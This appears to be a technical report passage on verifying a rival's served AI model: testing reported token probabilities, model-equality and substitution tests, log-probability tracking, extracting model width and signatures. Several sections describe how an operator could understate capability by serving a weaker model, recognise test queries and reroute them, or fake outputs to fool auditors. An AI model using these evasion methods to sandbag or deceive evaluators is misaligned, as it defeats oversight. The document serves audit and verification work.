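Here rₜ is the distribution reported at position t, yₜ is the token drawn there, and H is the entropy. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that the two sides converge as the text gets longer, even though each token depends on all the earlier ones. They also gave a formula for the standard deviation of the gap:

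λ = (1/N) × √(Σₜ λₜ²)

where λₜ is the standard deviation of the surprise at position t. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds k standard deviations with probability at most 1/k².

Suppose every position in a 200-token text has two possible tokens, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that the server reports as 0.75 and 0.25. The reported entropy is 0.562 nats, but the average surprise will be about 0.397. If the reports were true, the average surprise would have a standard deviation of 0.034, so the gap of 0.165 is 4.9 standard deviations. The chance of so large a gap under true reports is at most about 4% by Chebyshev's inequality, and about one in a million by the normal approximation.

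This check can miss false probabilities. If one of the two tokens appears 90% of the time but the server reports 0.5 for each, the surprise is ln 2 whichever token appears. The entropy is also ln 2, so the two values match exactly.

The evaluator can close the gap by betting against the reports. Before each token appears, it makes its own forecast qₜ, perhaps using a model of its own, and afterwards it multiplies together the ratios

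qₜ(yₜ) / rₜ(yₜ)

If the reports are true, this product has an expected value of at most 1 whatever the evaluator forecasts, so it has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 20. Even a far better model wouldn't help the evaluator, because the tokens come from the reported distribution. Suppose instead that the server reports 0.5 and 0.5, while the evaluator correctly forecasts 0.9 and 0.1. The logarithm of the product then grows by an average of 0.37 per token and passes ln 20, or about 3.0, after roughly eight tokens.

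These checks are still possible when an interface lists only the top 20 tokens. The evaluator treats all the unlisted tokens as a single outcome, whose probability is 1 minus the sum of the listed probabilities. The evaluator then can't detect lies about how the server divides that probability among the unlisted tokens.

The checks also depend on the operator choosing the reported probabilities before drawing the token. An operator who draws the token first can report near certainty for whichever one came up, making the model look more confident than it is. Repeating a few questions exposes this, because the reported distribution changes with the draw.

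An operator can reliably pass all these checks only by sampling its text from the distribution it reports. To make the model look weaker, it must therefore serve worse text, at least to the evaluator.

### What the theory of distribution testing adds

Theoretical computer scientists study how many samples it takes to decide whether an unknown distribution over n outcomes matches a stated one or differs from it by at least ε. They measure the difference by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Deciding from samples alone takes about √n/ε² draws, ignoring constants. For one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 and an ε of 0.1, that is about 32,000 draws. Ten-token answers have 10⁵⁰ possible outcomes, so the same test would take about 10²⁷ draws, which is infeasible.

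Canonne and Rubinfeld (2014), in *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data*, considered a tester who can also ask for the probability of any outcome, much as an evaluator with scoring access can. The number of queries then falls to about 1/ε, however many outcomes there are. Estimating the distance between two distributions takes about 1/ε² queries, because the distance is an average that the tester can compute from samples:

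distance(D, D*) = average over y drawn from D of max(0, 1 − D*(y)/D(y))

An evaluator could use this formula to measure how much a rival's model has changed since its last version, by drawing answers from one version and comparing their probabilities under both. A few hundred answers to a question would give a rough estimate. Canonne and Rubinfeld show that the method tolerates small proportional errors in the reported probabilities. But they assume that the reports are otherwise accurate, so their efficiency gains do not apply to a server that falsifies them.

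Later work drops that assumption. *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) studies how an untrusted "prover" who knows the distribution can help a tester who has only samples. The prover can write down the entire distribution, and the tester can check this description with about √n/ε² samples. For some claims, a written proof doesn't reduce the number of samples needed. Checking that a distribution is uniform, for example, takes about √n samples however long the proof is. For certain properties, the tester can use far fewer samples by exchanging messages with the prover, provided that it keeps its random choices private. In one of the paper's examples, the number falls from roughly √n to a constant.

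*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) extended this to quantities that evaluators care about, including entropy. A tester working alone needs about N/log N samples to estimate the entropy of a distribution over N outcomes. If the tester and prover exchange two messages, about √N samples are enough to verify a claimed value. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is about 300 samples instead of 9,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

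The chain rule makes these results more useful for language models than the figure of 10⁵⁰ suggests. An evaluator who can supply the start of a reply can test one token's distribution at a time, at chosen positions, instead of the distribution over whole answers. If the server misreports the probability of a long answer, it must also misreport the probability of at least one token in that answer.

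The theory assumes that the tester draws samples from the true distribution independently of the prover. That assumption fails when a rival runs the server, because the rival supplies both the samples and the claims about them. The proofs can then establish only that the samples and claims agree, not that the samples came from the rival's best model. Transcripts collected from ordinary users come closer to independent samples, since the rival cannot tailor them to the evaluator.

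*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) applies the same theory to AI audits. A model's owner claims, for example, that it is 80% accurate, and supports the claim with evaluations that an auditor spot-checks. To verify the figure to within a margin g, the owner performs about 1/g² evaluations and the auditor about 1/g. With a margin of 5 points, that is on the order of 400 for the owner and 20 for the auditor. The method also covers calibration and the rate of harmful outputs. But it requires the owner to freeze the model before the audit, and it does not cover an owner who changes the model after learning the questions. It suits an owner who wants a product certified, and a rival under investigation is rarely in that position.

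Biswas, Bun and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles*, describe a cheat that resembles consistent understatement. Their tester can restrict sampling to any two outcomes and compare how often each appears. A prover who exaggerates or understates every probability by the same factor passes all such comparisons, because the ratios do not change. Biswas and colleagues catch this prover by verifying the actual probability of a few outcomes. An evaluator facing consistent understatement has no true probability to check against, because every value it can measure comes from the weaker model.

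### Consistent understatement

Suppose a rival has a strong model, P, and a weak one, W. Whatever the evaluator asks, the server runs W, samples from it and reports its probabilities. Compare this with a second rival that has only W and serves it honestly. Given the same query, both servers return any particular reply with the same probability. The evaluator may choose its next query in light of the earlier replies, but those have the same distribution in both cases, and so does the next reply. By induction, the complete records have the same distribution after any number of queries. Therefore

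P(test raises an alarm | P hidden, W served) = P(test raises an alarm | only W exists, W served)

A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest servers running W has a 5% chance of catching a rival that serves W to understate its capabilities. More questions, better statistics and full logits don't improve those odds. Permission to fine-tune the model through the interface doesn't help either, because the operator can fine-tune W as instructed and return the result.

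A server that applies the same constant temperature to the text it samples and the probabilities it reports behaves exactly like an honest server with a slightly different model, because dividing every logit by a constant has the same effect as dividing the weights of the model's final layer by it. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, found that a model's complete log-probabilities lie on a high-dimensional ellipse, which a constant temperature only rescales. Someone who already has the ellipse's parameters can therefore still recognise the model. An outsider would have to estimate them, which would take about 8.4 million complete outputs for a model the size of Llama 3 8B.

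*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues, 2026) shows that the order in which a model ranks tokens can identify it. Such a signature does not expose the weaker model W either, because W would produce its own genuine signature.

The argument is valid, but its premises may not hold in practice. The first is that the evaluator has only queries and replies. Intelligence agencies usually have more, such as estimates of a rival's chips and electricity use, its published research, or reports from its staff. They have reason to be suspicious if a laboratory has enough computing power for a much stronger model than the one it serves, though it may have used that power badly. Response times would reveal little, because the server actually runs W.

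W must also be believable as the rival's best model. An old model would look out of date next to other developers' models, and the rival would contradict that claim if it announced a scientific result that W could not have produced. A rival could make a more plausible W by training a copy of P to do badly in a few dangerous subjects. A gap in W's knowledge would not prove concealment, because an honest developer that had removed those subjects from its training data might produce a similar model.

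The premise most open to attack is that the server runs W on every query. A company that earns its money from P will want to sell P to its customers and show W only to evaluators, so it has to tell them apart. If it has a 99% chance of recognising each of an agency's queries and the agency sends 300, it has only about a 5% chance of recognising them all. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it sends a single ordinary-looking query per prompt, though it also requires a trusted copy of the model. An agency could also buy access through ordinary customers, or compare its results with theirs.

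Token probabilities make each of the operator's mistakes easier to notice. Suppose P gives the correct answer to a hard question a probability of 0.6 and W gives it 0.001. If one query reaches P by mistake, an evaluator who sees only text has a 60% chance of seeing the correct answer, and might dismiss it as luck. An evaluator who sees the probability can ask again and will see it fall from 0.6 to 0.001, a difference that numerical noise would not explain.

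Complete log-probabilities allow a further check. According to Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, a model's outputs satisfy linear constraints that an outsider can work out from about as many outputs as the model has embedding dimensions, often a few thousand. An evaluator could learn the constraints from replies to ordinary questions and check whether replies to test questions satisfy them. This would catch a careless switch between two unrelated models, but not an operator who made W from P and left the final layer unchanged.

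Mistaking ordinary queries for tests also causes problems for the operator. If it does this with 1% of ten million daily queries, the weaker model answers 100,000 of them a day, and customers may compare the replies they get. The operator could avoid the problem by giving everyone W, but it would lose the income that P could earn. It would also have to start before anyone outside used P, since old transcripts would show what P could do.

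Concealment is therefore hard to sustain for a model that a company sells widely, but easy for one that a government builds for its own use and that nobody outside queries. In the second case the rival hardly needs to deceive anyone, because it can serve W honestly, say nothing about P, and leave the same record as if it had lied.

### Proving ability one token at a time

A low loss on secret text is hard to fake when the evaluator computes the probabilities itself. Under the right conditions, a test on the rival's server can also give a lower bound on the model's predictive ability, even if the evaluator doesn't trust the operator.

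The evaluator needs a text that nobody on the rival's side has seen. It sends the opening, and the server must return a probability for every possible next token in the vocabulary, with the probabilities adding up to 1. The evaluator reveals the actual token only after receiving these probabilities, then records the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the server gave it. It repeats this to the end of the text, and the average surprise is the prediction loss.

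Let b be the best forecast that the operator can make from everything available to it, and r the distribution it reports. By its own forecast, the operator expects a loss of

−Σᵢ bᵢ ln rᵢ = H(b) + Σᵢ bᵢ ln(bᵢ / rᵢ)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when r and b are the same. Any misreport therefore raises the expected loss. If the operator believes that one of two tokens has a probability of 0.9, its options are:

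| Reported probability | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | 0.398 |
| 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.470 |

The operator's best forecast may differ from the model's raw output. If the model is overconfident, for example, flattening its probabilities will improve the score. The conclusion still holds, because whatever procedure produced the reports can predict unseen text with the measured loss. In this case the procedure is the model plus the correction, so the rival has a better predictor than the model alone.

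Luck can account for only a small part of a good score. If the surprise at each position has a standard deviation of 1.5 nats around its expected value, the average over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.015 nats. Luck would improve an operator's score by 0.03 nats or more only about 2% of the time.

The operator must report its probabilities before it sees the next token. With ordinary scoring access, the evaluator sends the whole text at once, so the operator can see every token it is supposed to predict. It can then report 0.99 for each one and get a loss of 0.01 without running a model. Requiring a full distribution at each position would not prevent this, because the operator could build one around the answer. The probabilities also have to add up to 1. If the evaluator asked about one candidate token at a time without checking the total, the operator could report 0.9 for every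 candidate.

On a multiple-choice test with a secret answer key, the operator has to divide the probability among the options without being told which is right, so misreporting cannot raise its expected log-probability score. An evaluator who sends only the correct answer for scoring reveals the key. The evaluator could instead send several plausible answers and check that their probabilities add up to no more than 1. But an operator may recognise the right answer among them without being able to produce it, so a high score on such a list is weaker evidence of capability than a correct answer written from scratch.

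Few interfaces return anything close to a full distribution. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts' models, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities per token. A short list can still give a valid bound if the evaluator divides the remaining probability equally among the unlisted tokens. In the earlier example, where 100,000 unlisted tokens share 2% of the probability, each correct token missing from the list adds 15.4 nats to the total loss. The score will understate the model's capability, so the bound is looser but still valid.

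The procedure is slow but affordable. A text of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 queries, one after another. If the evaluator resends all the preceding text with each query, the server processes about 50 million tokens, which would cost $87 at the price DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro. The evaluator can't reuse the text, because the rival has seen all of it by the end.

A good score is weak evidence about rare behaviours. An operator who reports a probability of one in 10,000 for a token whose true probability is one in 1,000 raises the expected loss at that position by only 0.0014 nats, so it can hide a dangerous reply with almost no effect on its score. A poor score is even less informative, because an operator who wants its model to look weak can report worse forecasts.

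The ability may also come from systems other than the declared model. The operator could consult a search engine, an undeclared stronger model or a foreign company's service. It could also combine several models, giving more weight to those that have predicted the text well so far. With eight models and 10,000 tokens, a standard method of combining them scores at most 0.0002 nats per token worse than using the best of the eight throughout. A short time limit for each reply would rule out human experts, but not other software.

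How much this help matters depends on its source. If the operator used its own unannounced model, the score reflects an ability the rival really has. If the help came from another country's service, the rival may lose it when that service closes its account. If someone leaked the text, the score is not evidence of predictive ability. Because a leak could explain an unexpectedly good result, the agency should repeat the test with texts from separate sources before relying on it.

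## Checking a server against a known model

The checks described so far use only what the server returns. An evaluator who also has a reference copy of the declared model, or recordings of its earlier answers, can compare the server's answers with them to check whether it runs that model. This can expose a rival that declares one model and serves another, or that switches models when an evaluation begins. A rival that consistently understates its capabilities by declaring a weak model and serving it will still pass.

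If the developer has published the weights, the evaluator can run them and compare the token probabilities with those from the developer's own service or a third-party host. A mismatch may mean the service runs a compressed version, or a better version that the developer hasn't released. If the weights are secret, the evaluator can only compare the service's current probabilities with its earlier ones, or a reseller's probabilities with the developer's.

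Honest hosts of the same model can differ a good deal. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moonshot AI found only 61% to 72% similarity between some companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model and a reference version in how they called software tools.

### Comparing texts

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test that needs only text. The evaluator sends the same prompts to the server and to the reference copy, several times each. It then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If both sources run the same model, two answers from different sources should match as often as two answers from the same source. The test statistic is

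D = A(reference, reference) + A(server, server) − 2 × A(reference, server)

where A is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two reference answers match at 12 of 50 positions on average, two server answers at 14, and one of each at 9. Then D = 12 + 14 − 18 = 8, whereas identical models would give a value near zero. To judge whether 8 is large, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often chance alone produces a D that high.

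Gao and colleagues tested a way to check a server against a known model, using 25 Wikipedia passages and an average of ten 50-token continuations of each. The median chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model was 77.4%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It always detected a completely different model, except within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of substitutions.

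They then tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a particular model) that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a different model would have. Each test cost less than a dollar.

### Queries that look ordinary

A dishonest operator could easily notice a customer who sends the same prompt ten times and route those prompts to the genuine model. The rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this by sending each prompt to the server only once. The prompts come from real users' conversations, and the evaluator runs each one 100 times on a reference copy of the model on their own machines.

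The evaluator scores every answer by how the reference copy ranks its tokens. A token that the copy considers most probable has rank 1, the next has rank 2, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks. The evaluator then works out where the server's score falls among the 100 reference scores. If the server runs the same model, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts. If it runs another model, they tend to bunch together. With the n percentiles sorted as r₁, …, rₙ, the test measures the bunching by

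ω² = 1/(12n) + Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ)²

The term (2i − 1)/(2n) is where the i-th percentile would fall if they were evenly spaced.

To simulate a dishonest operator, Zhu and colleagues sent a share of the queries to a substitute model, and averaged the detection rate over all shares from 0 to 100%. A test that learned nothing would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Each method could request 100 answers from the server:

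| Substitute | Rank-based test | Test by Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, compressed to 4 bits | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| The same three models, compressed to 8 bits | 0.05–0.13 | 0.04–0.16 |
| Genuine model with a hidden jailbreaking prompt | 0.86–0.90 | 0.75–0.82 |

The rank-based test usually did better, but neither test reliably detected 8-bit compression. That matters little to an agency measuring capability if the compression barely weakens the model. The rank-based test is also less sensitive to trivial differences. One host left out the space at the start of each answer, and the test by Gao and colleagues flagged that host every time until the researchers restored the space.

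Zhu and colleagues did not test an operator who knows the method and reroutes the prompts most likely to reveal the switch. Everyday prompts would also miss the operator described earlier who switches models only for subjects such as pathogens, so an agency has to include questions on those subjects.

### What log-probabilities add

Detecting a small change in a model from its text alone takes many samples. Suppose an update raises a token's probability from 0.60 to 0.61. To detect this by counting tokens, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, an evaluator needs about 37,500 samples from before the update and as many from after it. If the server reports log-probabilities, the evaluator can instead look for a shift of 0.0165 in the reported value. These values vary slightly between requests, but if their standard deviation is 0.02, about 23 requests before the update and 23 after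 it are enough.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses this to monitor commercial services. The evaluator sends a prompt consisting of the letter "x", asks for one token of output and records the log-probabilities of the listed alternatives. It repeats this several times, averages each token's log-probability and compares the averages with those from an earlier date:

S = (1/n) × Σᵢ |āᵢ(now) − āᵢ(before)|

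Here n is the number of different tokens seen and āᵢ is the average for token i. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the evaluator uses the lowest value on that list. The evaluator shuffles the records, as in the test by Gao and colleagues, to see how large S would be by chance.

The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. They compared three methods by AUC, the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

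| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Text comparison by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |

The margins of error for the first two overlap, so the clearest gain on this measure is in cost. The gain in sensitivity is clearer for deleted weights. Log-probabilities reliably revealed the loss of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions required a loss of one in 16 and the text comparison a loss of half. Log-probabilities could also reveal a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every method had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less.

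The researchers also monitored 189 real endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but three involved models with published weights. Two of the companies they contacted did not reply and two declined to give details, so nobody has confirmed how many of the 37 were real.

An agency studying a closed foreign model can use this method to find out cheaply when its earlier test results have gone out of date. The agency can't tell from an alarm what caused it, which could be a new model, a new hidden prompt or new hardware. A suspicious operator could also recognise the prompt "x" and return stored values. Longer prompts work slightly better and look more natural, but they cost more.

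An operator can also keep reporting the old model's log-probabilities while generating text with the new one, so the agency still has to compare the reported log-probabilities with sampled text.

### Comparing recorded answers

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's factual errors to identify it. Every model knows common facts, so questions about them don't distinguish models. On very obscure questions, a model may guess differently each time. For some questions between these extremes, a model repeatedly gives the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, while other models answer differently. In one comparison, four models repeated their own recorded answers to such questions 84% to 93% of the time, but other models gave those answers 44% to 79% of the time.

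The evaluator first collects a few hundred of these questions, all with numerical answers, from a trusted endpoint. It asks them again to measure how often the model disagrees with itself, and takes the upper 99% confidence limit of that rate, p₀. If the suspect endpoint then gives k mismatches among n usable answers, the p-value is

P(X ≥ k), where X follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability p₀

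Suppose the trusted model contradicts 12 of its 300 recorded answers, or 4%. The upper limit is then about 7.5%, and the evaluator raises an alarm at about 31 mismatches.

Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families. They considered the 155 substitutions in which the false model was cheaper than the declared one or in the same price range, and the method detected all of them. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, or in 28 more on a larger set of models in September 2026. With none in 44 comparisons, the true rate of false alarms is probably below 7%.

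The method also tolerates differences in how companies set up a model. Across six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, it detected all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 honest cases. The test by Gao and colleagues flagged 29 of those 30 honest cases. These flags were correct by the test's own standard, because a new system prompt changes the distribution of answers, but an evaluator looking for a substituted model would count them as errors.

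Partial substitution is harder to catch. With two rounds of questions, the operator had to divert between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models, before the method caught it 95% of the time. A rival that diverted only the few requests it considered sensitive would probably escape detection.

Fang and colleagues tested 28 endpoints on six platforms that resell access to other companies' models, and flagged seven. Six were advertised as serving Anthropic's Claude models. The seventh, advertised as serving Z.ai's GLM-4.7, had a mismatch rate of 17.4%, compared with 4.6% for the reference. All four endpoints for DeepSeek-V3.2 passed. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers are inconsistent with the reference, but doesn't identify the cause.

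A foreign agency cannot use the method to independently check a closed model, because the trusted endpoint belongs to the rival. But an agency that buys access through a reseller to hide its identity could use the method to check that the reseller serves the rival's model. This would cost little, since a test of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model in the September set, cost about $0.67.

The four tests need different things from the evaluator and the server:

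| Test | What the evaluator holds | What the server returns | Answers requested from the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Sampled answers from the reference | Text | About 250 |
| Zhu and colleagues | A reference copy it can run | Text | 100 |
| *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* | Earlier log-probabilities | Log-probabilities of one token | 10 |
| Fang and colleagues | Recorded answers | Text | 105 to 681 |

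### Allowing for differences between machines

An evaluator with the weights still needs statistics, because the server's numbers rarely equal the evaluator's exactly, even when both run the same model. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling.

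These errors are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens with almost equal probabilities, and the rest of the text then differs. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen3 model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most probable token, and produced 80 different answers. Special software can remove most of this variation on identical hardware, but a foreign evaluator seldom knows what hardware the rival uses.

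Recomputation methods avoid the problem by keeping the two texts from diverging. The evaluator feeds the server's answer into its own copy of the model, which calculates token probabilities at every position in a single pass, based on the server's text up to that point. The evaluator can then accept small differences at each position.

In TOPLOC (Ong and colleagues, 2025), the server sends its text with a compact record of the 128 largest activations in the model's final hidden layer. The evaluator recomputes the activations and checks that they match within a set tolerance. LOGIC (2025) instead compares the 20 highest log-probabilities at selected positions. Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's tolerance, which is the same for every model, was too loose to detect compression. They also point out that a server could get around both methods by taking text from any source, running the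 declared model over it and sending the resulting numbers. The numbers would match even though the model had not generated the text.

DiFR closes the loophole by fixing the randomness in the choice of tokens. Most software picks a token by adding random noise gᵢ, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to each logit zᵢ and taking the largest total:

token = the i with the largest zᵢ + T × gᵢ

If the server and the evaluator use the same random seed, they add the same noise to each token's logit, and the server should write the token with the highest total. The toy model gives "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Perth" logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of T = 1, noise of 0.3, 1.1 and −0.2 brings the totals to 2.3, 2.1 and −0.2, so the server should write "Canberra". If it writes another token, the evaluator records how far that token's total falls below Canberra's, which is 0.2 for "Sydney" and 2.5 for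 "Perth". Rounding errors can explain a shortfall of 0.01 but not one of 2.5.

In the experiments by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of tokens from an honest server matched exactly. The average shortfall over 300 tokens distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. Detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 took a few thousand tokens in Llama 3.1 8B. This was harder in a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model when the server and the evaluator used different chips, because the evaluator had to allow for larger differences even from an honest server.

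A rival is unlikely to let a foreign agency choose its random seeds, but the agency can still check any service that offers a published model at temperature zero, where no noise is added and no seed is needed. Karvonen and colleagues checked several third-party hosts of Llama 3.1 8B this way. The method doesn't work on a closed model, because the evaluator doesn't have the weights to recompute with.

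### Inferring a model's width

Even without the weights, an evaluator who obtains enough log-probabilities can learn something about the model's structure. In its last step, the model turns its hidden state h, a list of d numbers, into logits by multiplying it by a matrix W with one row for each of the v tokens in the vocabulary:

z = W h = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h_d w_d

Here w₁, …, w_d are the columns of W. Every list of logits is a weighted sum of the same d columns, so all the model's outputs lie in a space of at most d dimensions, however large the vocabulary. d is the model's hidden dimension, or width. It is usually a few thousand, while v may be 100,000 or more.

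Suppose the toy model has a fourth token, "Melbourne", and a width of 2. The table gives its logits for three hidden states:

| Token | Row of W | h = (2, 1) | h = (−1, 2) | h = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Sydney | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Perth | (1, −2) | 0 | −5 | −3 |
| Melbourne | (−2, 1) | −3 | 4 | 0 |

The last column of logits equals 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. Any further output would also be a mixture of the first two, so an evaluator who had never seen W could work out that the width is 2. Log-probabilities are enough for this, because they differ from the logits by a constant that is the same for every token, and subtracting their average removes that constant.

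With real models, rounding errors mean that no output is an exact mixture of the others, so the evaluator uses singular value decomposition, which measures how much the outputs vary in each independent direction. The variation drops almost to zero after the d-th direction. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method to recover the widths of five out of six open models to within one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 dimensions in practice.

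Commercial interfaces listed only a few log-probabilities, but some let customers add a bias B to the logit of any token. A large bias pushes a token onto the list, and the evaluator then subtracts it:

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Here y is a reported log-probability and R is the token that was already most probable. With five tokens on the list, each query reveals four new logits. Carlini and colleagues found that two old OpenAI models, ada and babbage, have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Each measurement cost a dollar or two. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

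Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently estimated the same model's width from nearly 6,000 outputs. The variation in these outputs dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. Corrupted outputs can only make the estimated width too high, and developers tend to choose powers of two, so the researchers guessed 4,096. OpenAI and Google have since restricted their interfaces to make such measurements harder.

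Width is weak evidence of capability. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known models with a width of 4,096 have about 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model of that width could have many more. LLaMA 7B from 2023 and Olmo 3 8B from 2025 both have a width of 4,096, despite two years of progress in training methods. Post-training usually leaves width unchanged, so width, like prediction loss, would not reflect the large gains from reinforcement learning.

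An operator can also fake a larger width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding random noise in extra directions, too weak to noticeably affect its predictions. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) adds that when an earlier layer is narrower, the dimension count can overstate how many dimensions carry information.

The space of possible outputs is more useful for checking identity. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small Pythia model fitted that checkpoint's space but not the spaces of the checkpoints just before and after it. The space can also help explain why log-probability tracking raised an alarm. If the probabilities change but the space stays the same, the operator has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the space changes too, the operator has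 retrained the last layer or replaced the model.

### Signatures that outsiders can't easily forge

An outsider who has worked out this space can invent probabilities that fit it. In 2025, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a stricter signature, the ellipse from the previous section. Most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last step, so it lies on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse in many dimensions.

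The three hidden states in the table all have a squared length of 5. Since the logits of "Canberra" and "Sydney" equal the two hidden numbers, the squares of those logits add up to 5 in every genuine output. A forger who knew only the linear pattern might invent logits of 1, 1, −1 and −1. These fit the pattern, but the forgery can be detected because the first two squares add up to 2 instead of 5.

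To check an output, the evaluator reverses the last step and measures the length of the resulting hidden state. This requires a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary, the matrix W, and the scale and offset that the model applies after rescaling, but not the prompt or the rest of the model. Finlayson and colleagues compared outputs from four open models, and each output was several orders of magnitude closer to its own model's ellipse than to any other model's.

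Forging is much harder than checking because the forger first has to find the ellipse. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the model's width, and the computing time grows with its sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that the queries alone would cost more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4 Turbo's prices. Fitting the larger model's ellipse would take thousands of years on the 64 processors they used. They call the signature "forgery-resistant" rather than unforgeable because they can't rule out a faster method.

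This protection doesn't work against the model's owner, who knows the ellipse. Suppose the toy model's true hidden state is (2, 1), which gives "Canberra" a probability of 66%. The owner could instead report the log-probabilities for (−1, 2), which lower it to 0.6%. These log-probabilities would pass the check because they also lie on the ellipse. If the weights are public, anyone can do the same.

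The signature is more useful for proving where a record came from. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a law requiring developers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party, which could then settle disputes over whether a model produced a harmful output. A government could also use a deposited ellipse to convince its allies that it had not invented a rival's log-probabilities. Someone could still assemble a false transcript from genuine outputs to other prompts. But log-probabilities contain a lot of information about the preceding text, so the third party might notice that they don't match the transcript.

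For the signature based on token rankings, Finlayson and colleagues proved in 2026 that constructing a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Nobody yet knows whether someone could forge a single ranking without such a matrix.

Checking a ranking requires the declared model's last layer and a long list of tokens. Telling Olmo 3 8B from its post-trained version took the top 2,481 tokens and about half an hour of computing. Interfaces that return 20 tokens provide far too few. The signature is also sensitive to very small changes in the weights. After one training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001, none of the 100 full rankings tested fitted the updated model. Storing the weights at lower precision has the same effect, so an honest host of a compressed model would fail the check.

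### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Stronger guarantees require the operator's cooperation. With hardware attestation, a secure chip signs a statement of which software and weights it has loaded, and the evaluator checks the signature. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes using such chips to let outside evaluators study a model's internal computations without seeing its weights. It describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the software for evaluations. Two rival governments would also have to agree on whose chips to trust.

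A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trust in the chip. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then proves that each output came from those weights. The main obstacle is computing time. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, a system called zkLLM took 986 seconds to prepare the commitments and 803 seconds to produce the proof for each pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days for the commitments and 18 days for the proof.

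Either method could show that the reported probabilities came from the declared weights, which would rule out altered reports and secret switching between models. The rival could still have a better model than the one it declared.
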